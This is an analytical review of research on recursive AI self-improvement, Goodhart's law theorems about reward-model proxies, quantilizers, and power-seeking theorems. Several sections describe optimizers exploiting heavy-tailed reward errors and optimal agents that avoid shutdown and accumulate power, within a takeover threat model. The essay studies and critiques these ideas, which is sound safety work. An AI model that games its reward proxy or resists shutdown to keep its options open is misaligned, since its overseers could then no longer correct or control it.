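Elasticities can also change as AI improves. If AI systems take over the coding but can't judge which ideas are worth pursuing, human judgment becomes the scarce input, and better coding adds less and less. Computing power could also become scarce, since new ideas need experiments and large training runs. So could data, though Cunningham and colleagues also cite work arguing that most algorithmic progress makes better use of existing data.

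A shortage of computing power would slow self-improvement less if more research labor could replace it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes an attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure whether it can, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labor and computing power could replace each other, which would permit an explosion driven by software alone. When they accounted for the growing size of state-of-the-art experiments, neither input could readily replace the other, so computing power remained a bottleneck. The question is still unresolved because the same data support opposite answers depending on a modeling choice.

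Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from the broad ones that determine economic output. Only the narrow ones feed the core loop, so AI could get better at optimizing training code at an accelerating rate while its usefulness in messier work rose slowly, for instance because good data on that work were scarce. Breakthroughs in the narrow area might also improve broad capabilities. An AI system that discovered how to learn from very few examples would quickly become more useful in messier work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one.

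An acceleration can also be real but temporary. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. A hundredfold improvement there cuts the total from 100 units to 50.5, which almost doubles overall efficiency. Further work on the second stage then achieves little, because it can save at most another 0.5 units. Some components also have low limits of their own. A program that already uses half of what a chip can do can at most double that share. The result is a growth spurt, in which the total elasticity exceeds 1 for a while and then drops back.

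Money can loosen some of these constraints. More capable AI earns revenue, which pays for chips and data, which make AI more capable again. When the model includes these economic loops, acceleration can sustain itself even if the core loop is too weak to sustain it alone. The economic loops run more slowly than the core loop because data centers have to be built.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

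To find out whether the core loop is strong enough to sustain itself today, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so in the long run 1 percent more effort has yielded roughly 1 percent more efficiency. A 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

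The estimate of the actual figure is rougher. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time did not show a clear benefit to engineers from AI. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, somewhat more than half of what the growth model requires.

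Several inputs are weak, and their errors don't all run in the same direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2 to 4 percent per point by the same arithmetic. Faster engineers also don't speed up research as a whole proportionally. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the latest points on the index have probably been worth more than the early ones.

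The threshold also depends on how fast research effort and efficiency grew. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that effort tripled each year because they lacked data on how laboratories divide their spending. If effort grew faster than that, each unit of it achieved less, and the loop would need more than 15 percent. Faster growth in efficiency has the opposite effect. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate of about sixfold growth a year, which would lower the threshold to 9.4 percent with everything else unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues themselves list an estimate of tenfold growth, which would lower it to about 7 percent and put the loop above the threshold. The calibration is therefore good evidence that the loop is within a small factor of the threshold, but poor evidence about which side it is on.

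A second calibration reaches a similar result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two ways in which AI progress helps research. Greater capability lets AI perform a larger share of the tasks, and greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on tasks that AI already performs. A self-sustaining acceleration requires each to improve fast enough on its own. Capability seems to be doing so, while efficiency is close to the threshold. The acceleration occurred in 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty in that result, more than all the other inputs combined.

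### Delay, exhaustion and shared ideas

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and chain reactions. The number is *χa*/*σ*, where *a* is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that effect that survives testing, integration and training, and *σ* is how fast further progress gets harder. A small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles if the number is above 1, and its effect fades if the number is below 1. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, a number above 1 means that percentage growth rises with capability, which is also the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' model.

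In the basic version of the model, spending more on research doesn't change the number, because it speeds up the gains but also uses up the easy ideas faster. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that a loop is self-amplifying, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying may look like ordinary progress for some time. Growth is also limited by how long each gain takes to improve research. If the number is 1.5 and that takes half a year, a small advantage grows at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the laboratory does.

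Burtsev also assumes that any one research approach has a frontier where progress stops. In one scenario, the reproduction number starts at 0.75 and rises as more of AI's work makes it into successor systems. It reaches about 1.06 a fifth of the way to the frontier, then falls to 0.74 by the halfway point. The acceleration is temporary, but the ability gained from it remains. A new approach with a more distant frontier could start another period of acceleration.

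In these scenarios, the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback, 12 years with *a* = 3, and less than half a year with *a* = 15. Burtsev says that no data yet determine *a*, how *χ* changes with capability, or how fast the frontier hardens. These figures show how sensitive the result is to *a* and shouldn't be read as forecasts.

The model also bears on Hanson's view, from the 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, that progress comes from many small insights across a large community. As Yudkowsky later paraphrased it (Hanson had not confirmed the wording), no single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of the progress in computer science, even after AI reached human level. Hanson still expected rapid change, with a world economy that doubles in between a month and a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about whether one system would race ahead or everything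 would speed up together.

Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each picks up gains from the other's work at a strength of 0.4. Neither loop can sustain itself alone, but the pair has a combined reproduction number of 1.1. Burtsev's general result for networks therefore implies that Hanson's distributed process can sustain its own acceleration. This weakens the reassurance people may have drawn from the process being distributed, because finding no runaway loop inside any one company would not rule out one across the industry.

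### Arguments from diminishing returns

The most common objection to an intelligence explosion is that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses the example of chess, where large increases in computing power produce modest increases in skill. If machine design is similar and the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of intelligence, then intelligence after time *T* is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, and Genewein and colleagues cite him for the point that sustained growth toward infinity is a strong assumption.

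Chess is a less clear example than it seems, because whether the returns diminish depends on whether one measures an engine's rating or its odds of winning. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a steady rise in an engine's rating is also an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Nobody has shown which measure is the better guide to an engine's usefulness in research.

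A more general reply is that research can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, provided the research workforce grows fast enough. In a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues that the same essay describes, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. The exponent *p* is then 1 + *λ* − *β*, where *λ* is at most 1 and falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, *p* is 1.2 and growth accelerates despite diminishing returns. If *β* is 0.9 instead, *p* is 0.8 and growth slows. Pointing out that low-hanging fruit runs out therefore doesn't show that growth will slow, unless it comes with an estimate of how *β* compares with *λ*.

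The writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam starts from Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the gap between this figure and theirs comes from the inputs. For example, if METR's survey results replace the fourfold gain in their calculation, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that the data need to improve.

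Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, attributes four main arguments to Naam: AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, each increase in capability yields a smaller speedup than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and progress shows no sign of accelerating. Later evidence has weakened the last argument the most. METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the change. The argument about cost has held up better, since Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than before.

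The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, argues the opposite. Within a few years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem. Patel says AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI now excels, because researchers can check the results and many gains are available to anyone persistent enough to connect ideas from neighboring fields. But those may be the first gains to run out. When METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found improvements early and leveled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept making progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with skeptics that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive for it, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030.

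I think the diminishing-returns arguments succeed against Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and against any forecast that treats automation as sufficient for one. But they don't show that the total elasticity will stay below 1. Genewein and colleagues add that AI may partly offset the growing difficulty of research, since a system that proposes better hypotheses needs fewer experiments to find a good one.

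### Can a model teach itself without limit?

Some theorists look for limits that would hold however good the engineering was. Chen and colleagues describe Hector Zenil's result that a language model training on its own output can't keep improving forever unless it receives a continuing signal from outside or builds symbolic models of the world. The reason is that a model's own output gives it no new facts. If a model knows nothing about a distant island, training on a million pages it wrote about the island won't teach it any. Errors can also accumulate, and naive repeated training on a model's own output has made models worse.

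The survey also reports that, under certain assumptions, no finite number of internal revisions lets a program that rewrites its own code solve a class of problems that was uncomputable for it at the start. Repeated improvement therefore does not imply unbounded improvement. This does little to ease the practical worry, since a system could become far better than people at everything computers can do without gaining the ability to solve a new class of problems.

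Zenil's limit applies to closed loops, but AI laboratories mostly run open ones. A model can write 1,000 attempted proofs, pass them to a proof checker, and train on the one that is valid. The checker supplies about 10 bits of selection that the model alone could not. Running code, doing experiments and interacting with users also provide feedback. The question is then how much reliable feedback a laboratory can get, and how fast. Reliable feedback is easy to get for proofs and programs, but hard to get for judgments such as which research direction matters. Genewein and colleagues consider this evaluation problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement.

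### From faster research to different outcomes

Growth models track efficiency or benchmark scores, and even with a perfect model, there is no accepted way to convert either into bits of optimizing power or into probabilities for the state of the world. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that models in which *A* stands for efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labor and not, strictly speaking, in intelligence. The scales of benchmark indices are also partly a matter of convention. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, define capability as the exponential of the Epoch index. That choice doesn't affect their threshold, but it would matter a great deal for any claim that a system had become twice as powerful.

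Suppose a system can make *A* attempts at a problem before keeping the best, and *A* grows with *p* = 1.5. Between time 1.8 and time 1.98, *A* rises from 100 to 10,000, and optimizing power rises from about 7.5 bits to 14.1. If the values of the attempts follow a normal distribution, the best one improves from 2.5 standard deviations above average to 3.9. If they follow the power law with tail exponent 2, it improves tenfold, from 18 to 177. The same explosive growth in attempts can therefore bring a modest or a large improvement in the best result, depending on how the values are distributed. This calculation is deliberately simple and leaves out any new options that better AI creates.

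Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to connect jumps in AI systems directly to extreme damage. In the model, a control parameter fluctuates randomly, and the system stays in a safe state and causes no loss until the parameter passes a critical value. The safe state then disappears and the system jumps to a distant one, causing a loss that depends on how far it jumps. By Perrier's theorem, for very large losses, the chance of exceeding a given loss equals the chance that the parameter passes the critical value by some margin, which shrinks to zero as the loss grows. The chance of an extreme loss would then be practically the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and the losses would be heavy-tailed.

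The theorem assumes too much. If the margin shrinks to zero, the chance of exceeding any loss never falls below the chance of crossing the threshold, so every crossing would have to cause infinite damage. In Perrier's own working example, the size of the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so larger losses require a larger margin. Suppose the parameter is normally distributed, the threshold is 2 standard deviations above the mean, and the loss is the square of the jump. The chance of crossing is 2.3 percent, but the chance of a loss above 1 is 0.13 percent, and above 3 it is about 3 in 10 million. The jump leaves the parameter's light tail unchanged, and the losses would be heavy-tailed only if the parameter already was.

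The argument can be repaired with a different damage curve, one where damage is unlimited right at the threshold and shrinks further past it. Even a normally distributed parameter then produces heavy-tailed losses, because it has a small chance of landing very close to the threshold, where the damage is enormous. But it is hard to think of an AI system that would be most dangerous when it had only just crossed the threshold. Perrier suggests that candidates for the control parameter include computing resources, the degree of agency and the strength of attacks on the system, but doesn't settle on one, so nobody can yet measure it and see which curve applies.

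## Theorems on imperfect targets: what strong optimization selects

The calculations so far assumed that an optimizer ranks outcomes by their real value, but most optimizers rank them by a proxy, such as clicks, exam marks or a computer model's estimate of what people would approve of. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Recent theorems show that whether this happens depends mostly on how often the proxy is wrong by an enormous amount and whether those errors favor bad outcomes.

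### When half the gain is real

In the simplest model, the proxy is a sum, *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is real value and *X* is error. For example, an applicant's score on a hiring test might be skill plus luck on the day. Suppose skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Applicants who score 6 points above the mean then have, on average, 3 extra points of skill and 3 of luck, so half of the measured gain is real.

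An even split is most likely because the probability density of a normally distributed quantity falls exponentially with the square of its distance from the average. The squared distances add up to 9 + 9 = 18 for three points each of skill and luck, compared with 36 for six points of luck and no extra skill. In general, the real share of the gain is the variance of *V* divided by the sum of the variances of *V* and *X*. If luck had three times the variance of skill, a quarter of the gain would be real.

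An employer who hires the top scorer on a test from a thousand applicants gets someone 2.3 standard deviations above average in skill, compared with 3.2 if the employer could observe skill directly. With a million applicants, the figures are 3.4 and 4.9. The new employee will probably be less skilled than the test suggested, but being more selective never makes the employer worse off.

### When the errors are heavy-tailed

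Now suppose luck follows the power law used earlier, so that the chance of luck above *x* is 1/*x*². (Perhaps a few applicants have found some or all of the answers online.)

| Share of applicants hired | Average skill with normal luck | Average skill with power-law luck |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.06 |
| 0.01% | 2.8 | 0.02 |

If luck follows a power law, accepting only the highest scorers loses nearly all the benefit of the test, because those scorers are very lucky people of ordinary ability. To score above 100, an applicant needs about 100 points of luck, since nobody has close to that much skill. Only one applicant in 44 has two extra points of skill, and those points would only reduce the luck needed to 98, which is just 4 percent more likely than 100.

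*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version. If the error is independent of real value *V* and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then E[*V* | *U* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*] as the cut-off *t* on the proxy *U* rises, so in the limit selection adds nothing to expected real value. "Catastrophic" refers to the loss of this whole benefit. The selected outcomes are mediocre by human standards, and a disaster requires further assumptions.

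AI developers often rely on the KL penalty described earlier to contain errors in the proxy when they adjust a language model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, the proxy is a reward model trained on people's judgments. Kwa and colleagues showed that the penalty does not, in general, protect against heavy-tailed errors. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward *M* and any *ε* > 0, some adjusted model has an average reward above *M* and a KL divergence from the original below *ε*.

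In the power-law example, the average is 2 and the chance of a value above a million is one in a trillion. Raising that chance to 1 in 100,000 lifts the average to 22 with a KL divergence of only 0.00015 nats, whereas taking the best of a thousand draws gives up to 5.9. KL divergence is an average over outcomes, so it hardly changes when a very rare event becomes millions of times more likely. If real value is light-tailed, a KL divergence this small keeps its average close to the original, although the proxy's average can rise without limit.

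These adjusted models are only one kind of high-scoring model, and training may not find them. Capping the reward also rules them out, but a cap can distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system. If its reward for profits and losses is capped, it has no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### What light tails guarantee

The result is much more encouraging for light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that if *V* and *X* are independent and light-tailed, and *V* has no upper limit, then E[*V*] → ∞ under the model *π*\*(*β*) that maximizes E[*U*] − *β* × KL divergence, as the penalty *β* shrinks to zero.

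Exponential reweighting, described earlier, shows why. The best model multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(*b*(*V* + *X*)), with *b* = 1/*β*, which equals e^(*bV*) × e^(*bX*). Since *V* and *X* are independent, real value follows the same distribution as if the optimizer had ranked outcomes by real value alone with the same *b*. The error uses up part of the KL budget but doesn't lower real value.

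The theorem is slightly too broad, because its definition of light-tailed includes exponential distributions. Suppose *V* and *X* are exponentially distributed with averages of ½ and 1. As *b* rises toward 1, the average error goes to infinity while average real value climbs only from ½ to 1, and beyond that point no best model exists. The guarantee holds only if the error's tail thins out faster than an exponential tail. Kwa and colleagues state such a condition in a companion theorem about selection above a cut-off.

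In 2024 Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have light tails. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences, and used the larger model to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed, except that the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with very high rewards. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1 percent of the time would have used 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so it offered no way to reach a huge average reward with few nats.

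That is reasonable evidence about two small, old models. A sample of 16,000 can't reveal one-in-a-million errors, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the tail of the reward, which doesn't show how heavy the tail of the error is. The rewards tested here looked light-tailed, yet experiments described in a later section had found real quality falling under strong optimization. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors depend on real value.

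### Benign, weak and strong

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classified these effects by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scorers. The effect is weak if that correlation is near zero and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign category and redefined the others by what happens to the goal itself:

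| Regime | Real value as the cut-off on the proxy rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | Power-law goal, thinner-tailed error |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum, but the proxy stops being informative among top scorers | Normal goal and error |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, exponential error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Large errors that go with bad outcomes |

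In the benign case, a higher cut-off still selects better people, even though score and skill are only weakly correlated among those selected. If skill and luck are normally distributed, applicants who score above 10 have about 5 points more skill than average. The correlation between score and skill within this group is about 0.14 because their scores are bunched just above 10.

For the weak case, suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors are exponential with an average of 0.1. An outcome with quality *g* needs an error above *t* − *g* to pass a cut-off *t*. The chance of that is e^(−10*t*) × e^(10*g*), so raising the cut-off removes the same proportion of good and bad outcomes. Average quality levels off at about 0.9, and further selection doesn't change it.

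Power-law errors can make quality and score negatively correlated among outcomes that pass a cut-off, because an outcome that needs a larger error to pass also tends to overshoot by more. Suppose the cut-off is 10 and the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*³. An outcome of quality 0 that passes then scores 15 on average, while one of quality 1 scores 14.5. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations for this kind of error, average quality rises as selection gets stronger, then drops back to its level without selection. They call this effect strong, but it would be weak by the later definitions, because quality falls only to its original average, not to its minimum.

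El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the case of a bounded goal with power-law errors to draw a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be. Under this rule, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should not select less than about the top half. Selecting the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few measures of anything people care about correlate that closely with it. The rule is far too strict in some other cases. In their example where the goal also followed a power law, selection became harmful only at about the top one in 4 million, while the rule would have put the threshold near one in 256.

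### When errors depend on real value

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of real value, but often it isn't. For example, a confident style may help an essay with weak arguments more than it helps a careful one. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption for normally distributed quantities. If the goal has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, the real gain is (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) of the measured gain. When the variances are equal, this fraction is one half whatever the covariance.

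Majka and El-Mhamdi prove this for *a* > *b*, but more generally the result depends on the formula's numerator, which is the covariance between the goal and the proxy. So if goal and error are jointly normal, a proxy that is positively correlated with the goal among ordinary outcomes continues to help at any level of selection.

Other distributions offer no such reassurance, even with light tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, real value is standard normal. The error is zero for unusually good or bad outcomes, but for those within one standard deviation of average it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. A score above 10 then almost always belongs to an ordinary outcome with a large error, because the error exceeds 10 far more often than real value does. Real value levels off at 1 however high the cut-off. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the best of the ordinary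 outcomes need the least luck, so they come to dominate.)

Dependence between the error and real value can also make the result extremely bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case where the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of real value, but has a slightly heavier tail for worse outcomes. As selection on the proxy increases, average real value goes to minus infinity. Measuring the error's mean and variance at every level of real value would not reveal the problem.

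Majka and El-Mhamdi found that an error distribution with a thinner tail is not always safer. In their example, real value can't fall below zero, and large errors occur mostly when it is close to zero. If the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*², outcomes that score above 10 have an average real value of about 0.01. If it falls as 1/*x*³, the average is about 0.001. The thinner tail makes large errors rarer, but when they do occur, real value tends to be even closer to zero.

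### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail by omitting a feature that people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values." Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell turned a version of this claim into theorems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

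In this model, people value several features of the world, all features draw on limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. If optimization converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the system could lower that feature a little and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and a feature at level *s* uses *s*² of 100 available units. The system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two features at 7, for a total value of 16. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, optimizing it first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four features are at 5. Further optimization raises the proxy to 14.1 but lowers the total to 14.1, because diversity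 and well-being fall to zero. The early improvement would not have revealed that this decline was coming.

The loss here is modest because the omitted features can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimization eventually pushes total value below any chosen level if two conditions hold: an omitted feature can fall far enough, and going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns tend to produce the second condition, since each further gain in revenue is worth less and reduces well-being by more.

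The conclusion fails when these assumptions are false. A factory judged only on output still has reason to oil its machines, because maintenance, which the proxy omits, supports output instead of competing with it. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's remark is less obvious when the target is modest and the variables in the objective only need plausible values, as with a factory that has to make exactly 100 widgets.

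Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. If the system must leave every omitted feature unchanged, optimizing a proxy that values the remaining features correctly can only improve matters, though no one knows how to enforce this for a long and partly unknown list of features. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the moment. This guarantees improvement while some features matter more than others, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. An AI system accelerating its own development would make that last condition harder to meet.

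### Does optimization need a limit?

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these theorems to argue that developers must limit optimization. Training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly, because data, model size and computing time are finite, and the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Some error is therefore inevitable, and nobody can know how heavy its tail is, because the true goal can't be written down. Avoiding strong Goodhart would require the error to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they consider unlikely for general-purpose systems. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will become harmful, they conclude that developers must either stop training early or restrict what the model can represent.

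The first steps are hard to dispute, but the step to strong Goodhart as "a plausible default" is weak. We can't infer from the existence of an error how heavy its tail is or how it depends on the goal. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover specific families of distributions. Within those families, strong optimization returns the goal to its average when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of the goal, and drives it to its minimum only when the error depends on the goal in a particular way.

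Developers who don't know the tail exactly can still learn about it by having experts judge a sample of highly optimized outputs, and they can stop if quality starts to fall. This works less well when failures are rare, when experts can't judge the outputs, or when the first failure is irreversible. Maier and colleagues expect loss of control over AI to be irreversible, but that expectation rests on claims about power-seeking, which the Goodhart theorems don't establish.

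If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody knows whether the proposed limit lies before or after it. Stopping training early also leaves a model further from its objective, which is one of the errors that the argument starts from, and users can still draw a million outputs and keep the highest-scoring one. The theorems support the narrower conclusion that a good correlation among ordinary outcomes is poor evidence about highly optimized ones. Developers therefore need evidence from the range in which they intend to operate, and some bound on the damage if that evidence is wrong.

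### Choosing at random from the top

Quantilizers provide a bound of this kind. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, summarized in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by the proxy. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent.

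No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so no expected harm can grow by more than that factor, including harms nobody anticipated. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million tries, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in 10,000. Among all strategies with the same bound, quantilizers have the highest average proxy score. For example, picking the best of 100 draws also makes no outcome more than 100 times as likely, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, while a random choice from the top 1 percent averages 2.7.

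This bound is stricter than a limit on KL divergence. The earlier example, which raised an average from 2 to 22 with almost no KL divergence, made some outcomes ten million times as likely, which a 0.01-quantilizer cannot do.

Quantilizers limit harm but are also less useful. A quantilizer never takes an action that the base distribution rules out, however good the action is, and a smaller *q* improves proxy scores only by loosening the bound on harm. The bound doesn't guarantee much benefit. Hiring at random from the top 1 percent of applicants is a 0.01-quantilizer, and when luck followed a power law, it gained only 0.2 points of skill.

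*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee of good overall performance also requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate an action. Otherwise, the quantilizer might discard an ordinary-looking action with an enormous hidden benefit. In all three of Carey's tests, which used simple control tasks and games, quantilizers beat systems that maximized the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more favorable theoretical result for cases where high-reward states are plentiful and only a small fraction of all states report a false reward. In these cases, choosing at random among the high-reward states loses little, whereas ordinary reward maximization can lose nearly everything.

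Repeated decisions weaken the bound. Ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions ten billion times as likely, which matters if the harm comes from the sequence as a whole. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an efficient method for many-step problems, but it assumes that harms at different steps are independent.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers, and this is the objection that matters most for recursive self-improvement. MIRI's partial answer was that a quantilizer will rarely hand decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution. This answer works for a system that manages a warehouse, where hardly anyone would respond to a late delivery by building a powerful optimizer. In an AI laboratory, however, building more powerful optimizers is ordinary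 work, so a base distribution drawn from the staff's behavior would give it a high probability.

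## Theorems on power-seeking: outcomes that many goals favor

An observer who doesn't know an optimizer's goal may still be able to predict some of what it will do, because different goals can call for the same means. Someone who doesn't know a traveler's destination can expect the traveler to carry money and a charged phone. The instrumental convergence thesis applies this idea to AI. In Nick Bostrom's 2012 version, certain means help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Proposed examples include survival, resources, information and greater intelligence.

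The thesis doesn't rely on AI having a survival instinct. Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador objected in 2019 that AI never developed one because it never had to evolve, but several theorists have tried to derive the thesis from the structure of choices alone.

### Three goals out of four

Suppose an agent must choose between a left path that leads only to shutdown and a right path that leads to a choice of three other end states. The agent cares only about where it ends up, and the reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four end states is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is on the right three times in four. An observer who knows none of the rewards can therefore predict that the agent will probably go right.

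In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) replace the bet with a count that needs no probabilities. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and the other end states are worth 6, 3 and 0, so the agent goes left. Swapping the 10 with any other reward makes it go right. Of the 24 ways to assign these rewards to the end states, 18 send the agent right. The count is the same for any four different numbers. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favor an option if, for every reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor that option as favor the alternative.

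The theorems concern optimal policies, which are rules for choosing actions that earn the most reward over time. They apply to Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves among finitely many states and collects a reward in each. One theorem compares two actions that each lead to a part of the environment the agent can't otherwise reach. If the first part contains a relabeled copy of everything in the second, most reward functions favor the first action. Another theorem shows that agents maximizing average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in the larger of two sets of lasting outcomes, again if the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. A system that has shut down stays in one state forever, so most reward functions lead such an agent to avoid shutdown if it could reach several other lasting states. In Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over"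 screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, a state from which it can reach one lasting outcome has power 1/2, a state with two has 2/3, and a state with three has 3/4. These are the average highest values of one, two and three random draws.

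Turner and colleagues give an example in which optimal agents usually choose the state with less power. It is like a choice between two roads. The first leads to town A, from which the agent can go on to B and then C. The second leads straight to B, from which it can reach C but not A. The agent can settle in any town it reaches, so the first road gives it more power (3/4 versus 2/3). But the first road is better only one time in three, when A is the best town. Otherwise, going through A delays the agent's arrival somewhere better. The theorems exclude such cases by requiring the two paths to lead to separate places, as irreversible choices often do.

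Trained systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the tendency also holds for non-optimal systems if changing the goal can redirect them. Suppose that each goal that makes a system choose from set A can be rearranged into *n* goals that make it choose from set B, and that no two of the original goals share a rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many goals lead to B as to A. At the fork, *n* is 3. The result covers even a system that always heads for the worst end state, because swapping rewards redirects it just as well, but it doesn't cover a system that goes left whatever its goal is.

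### From open options to catastrophe

Even if agents tend to keep their options open, it doesn't follow that AI would take over. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, identifies the missing steps. Agents have several goals at once, so they may not use every available means to get something, even if it is useful for many goals. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught. Agents can also seek a limited amount of something, as most people want a salary without wanting to rule the world. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded.

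Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that they have no formal account of when one agent's power-seeking disempowers others.

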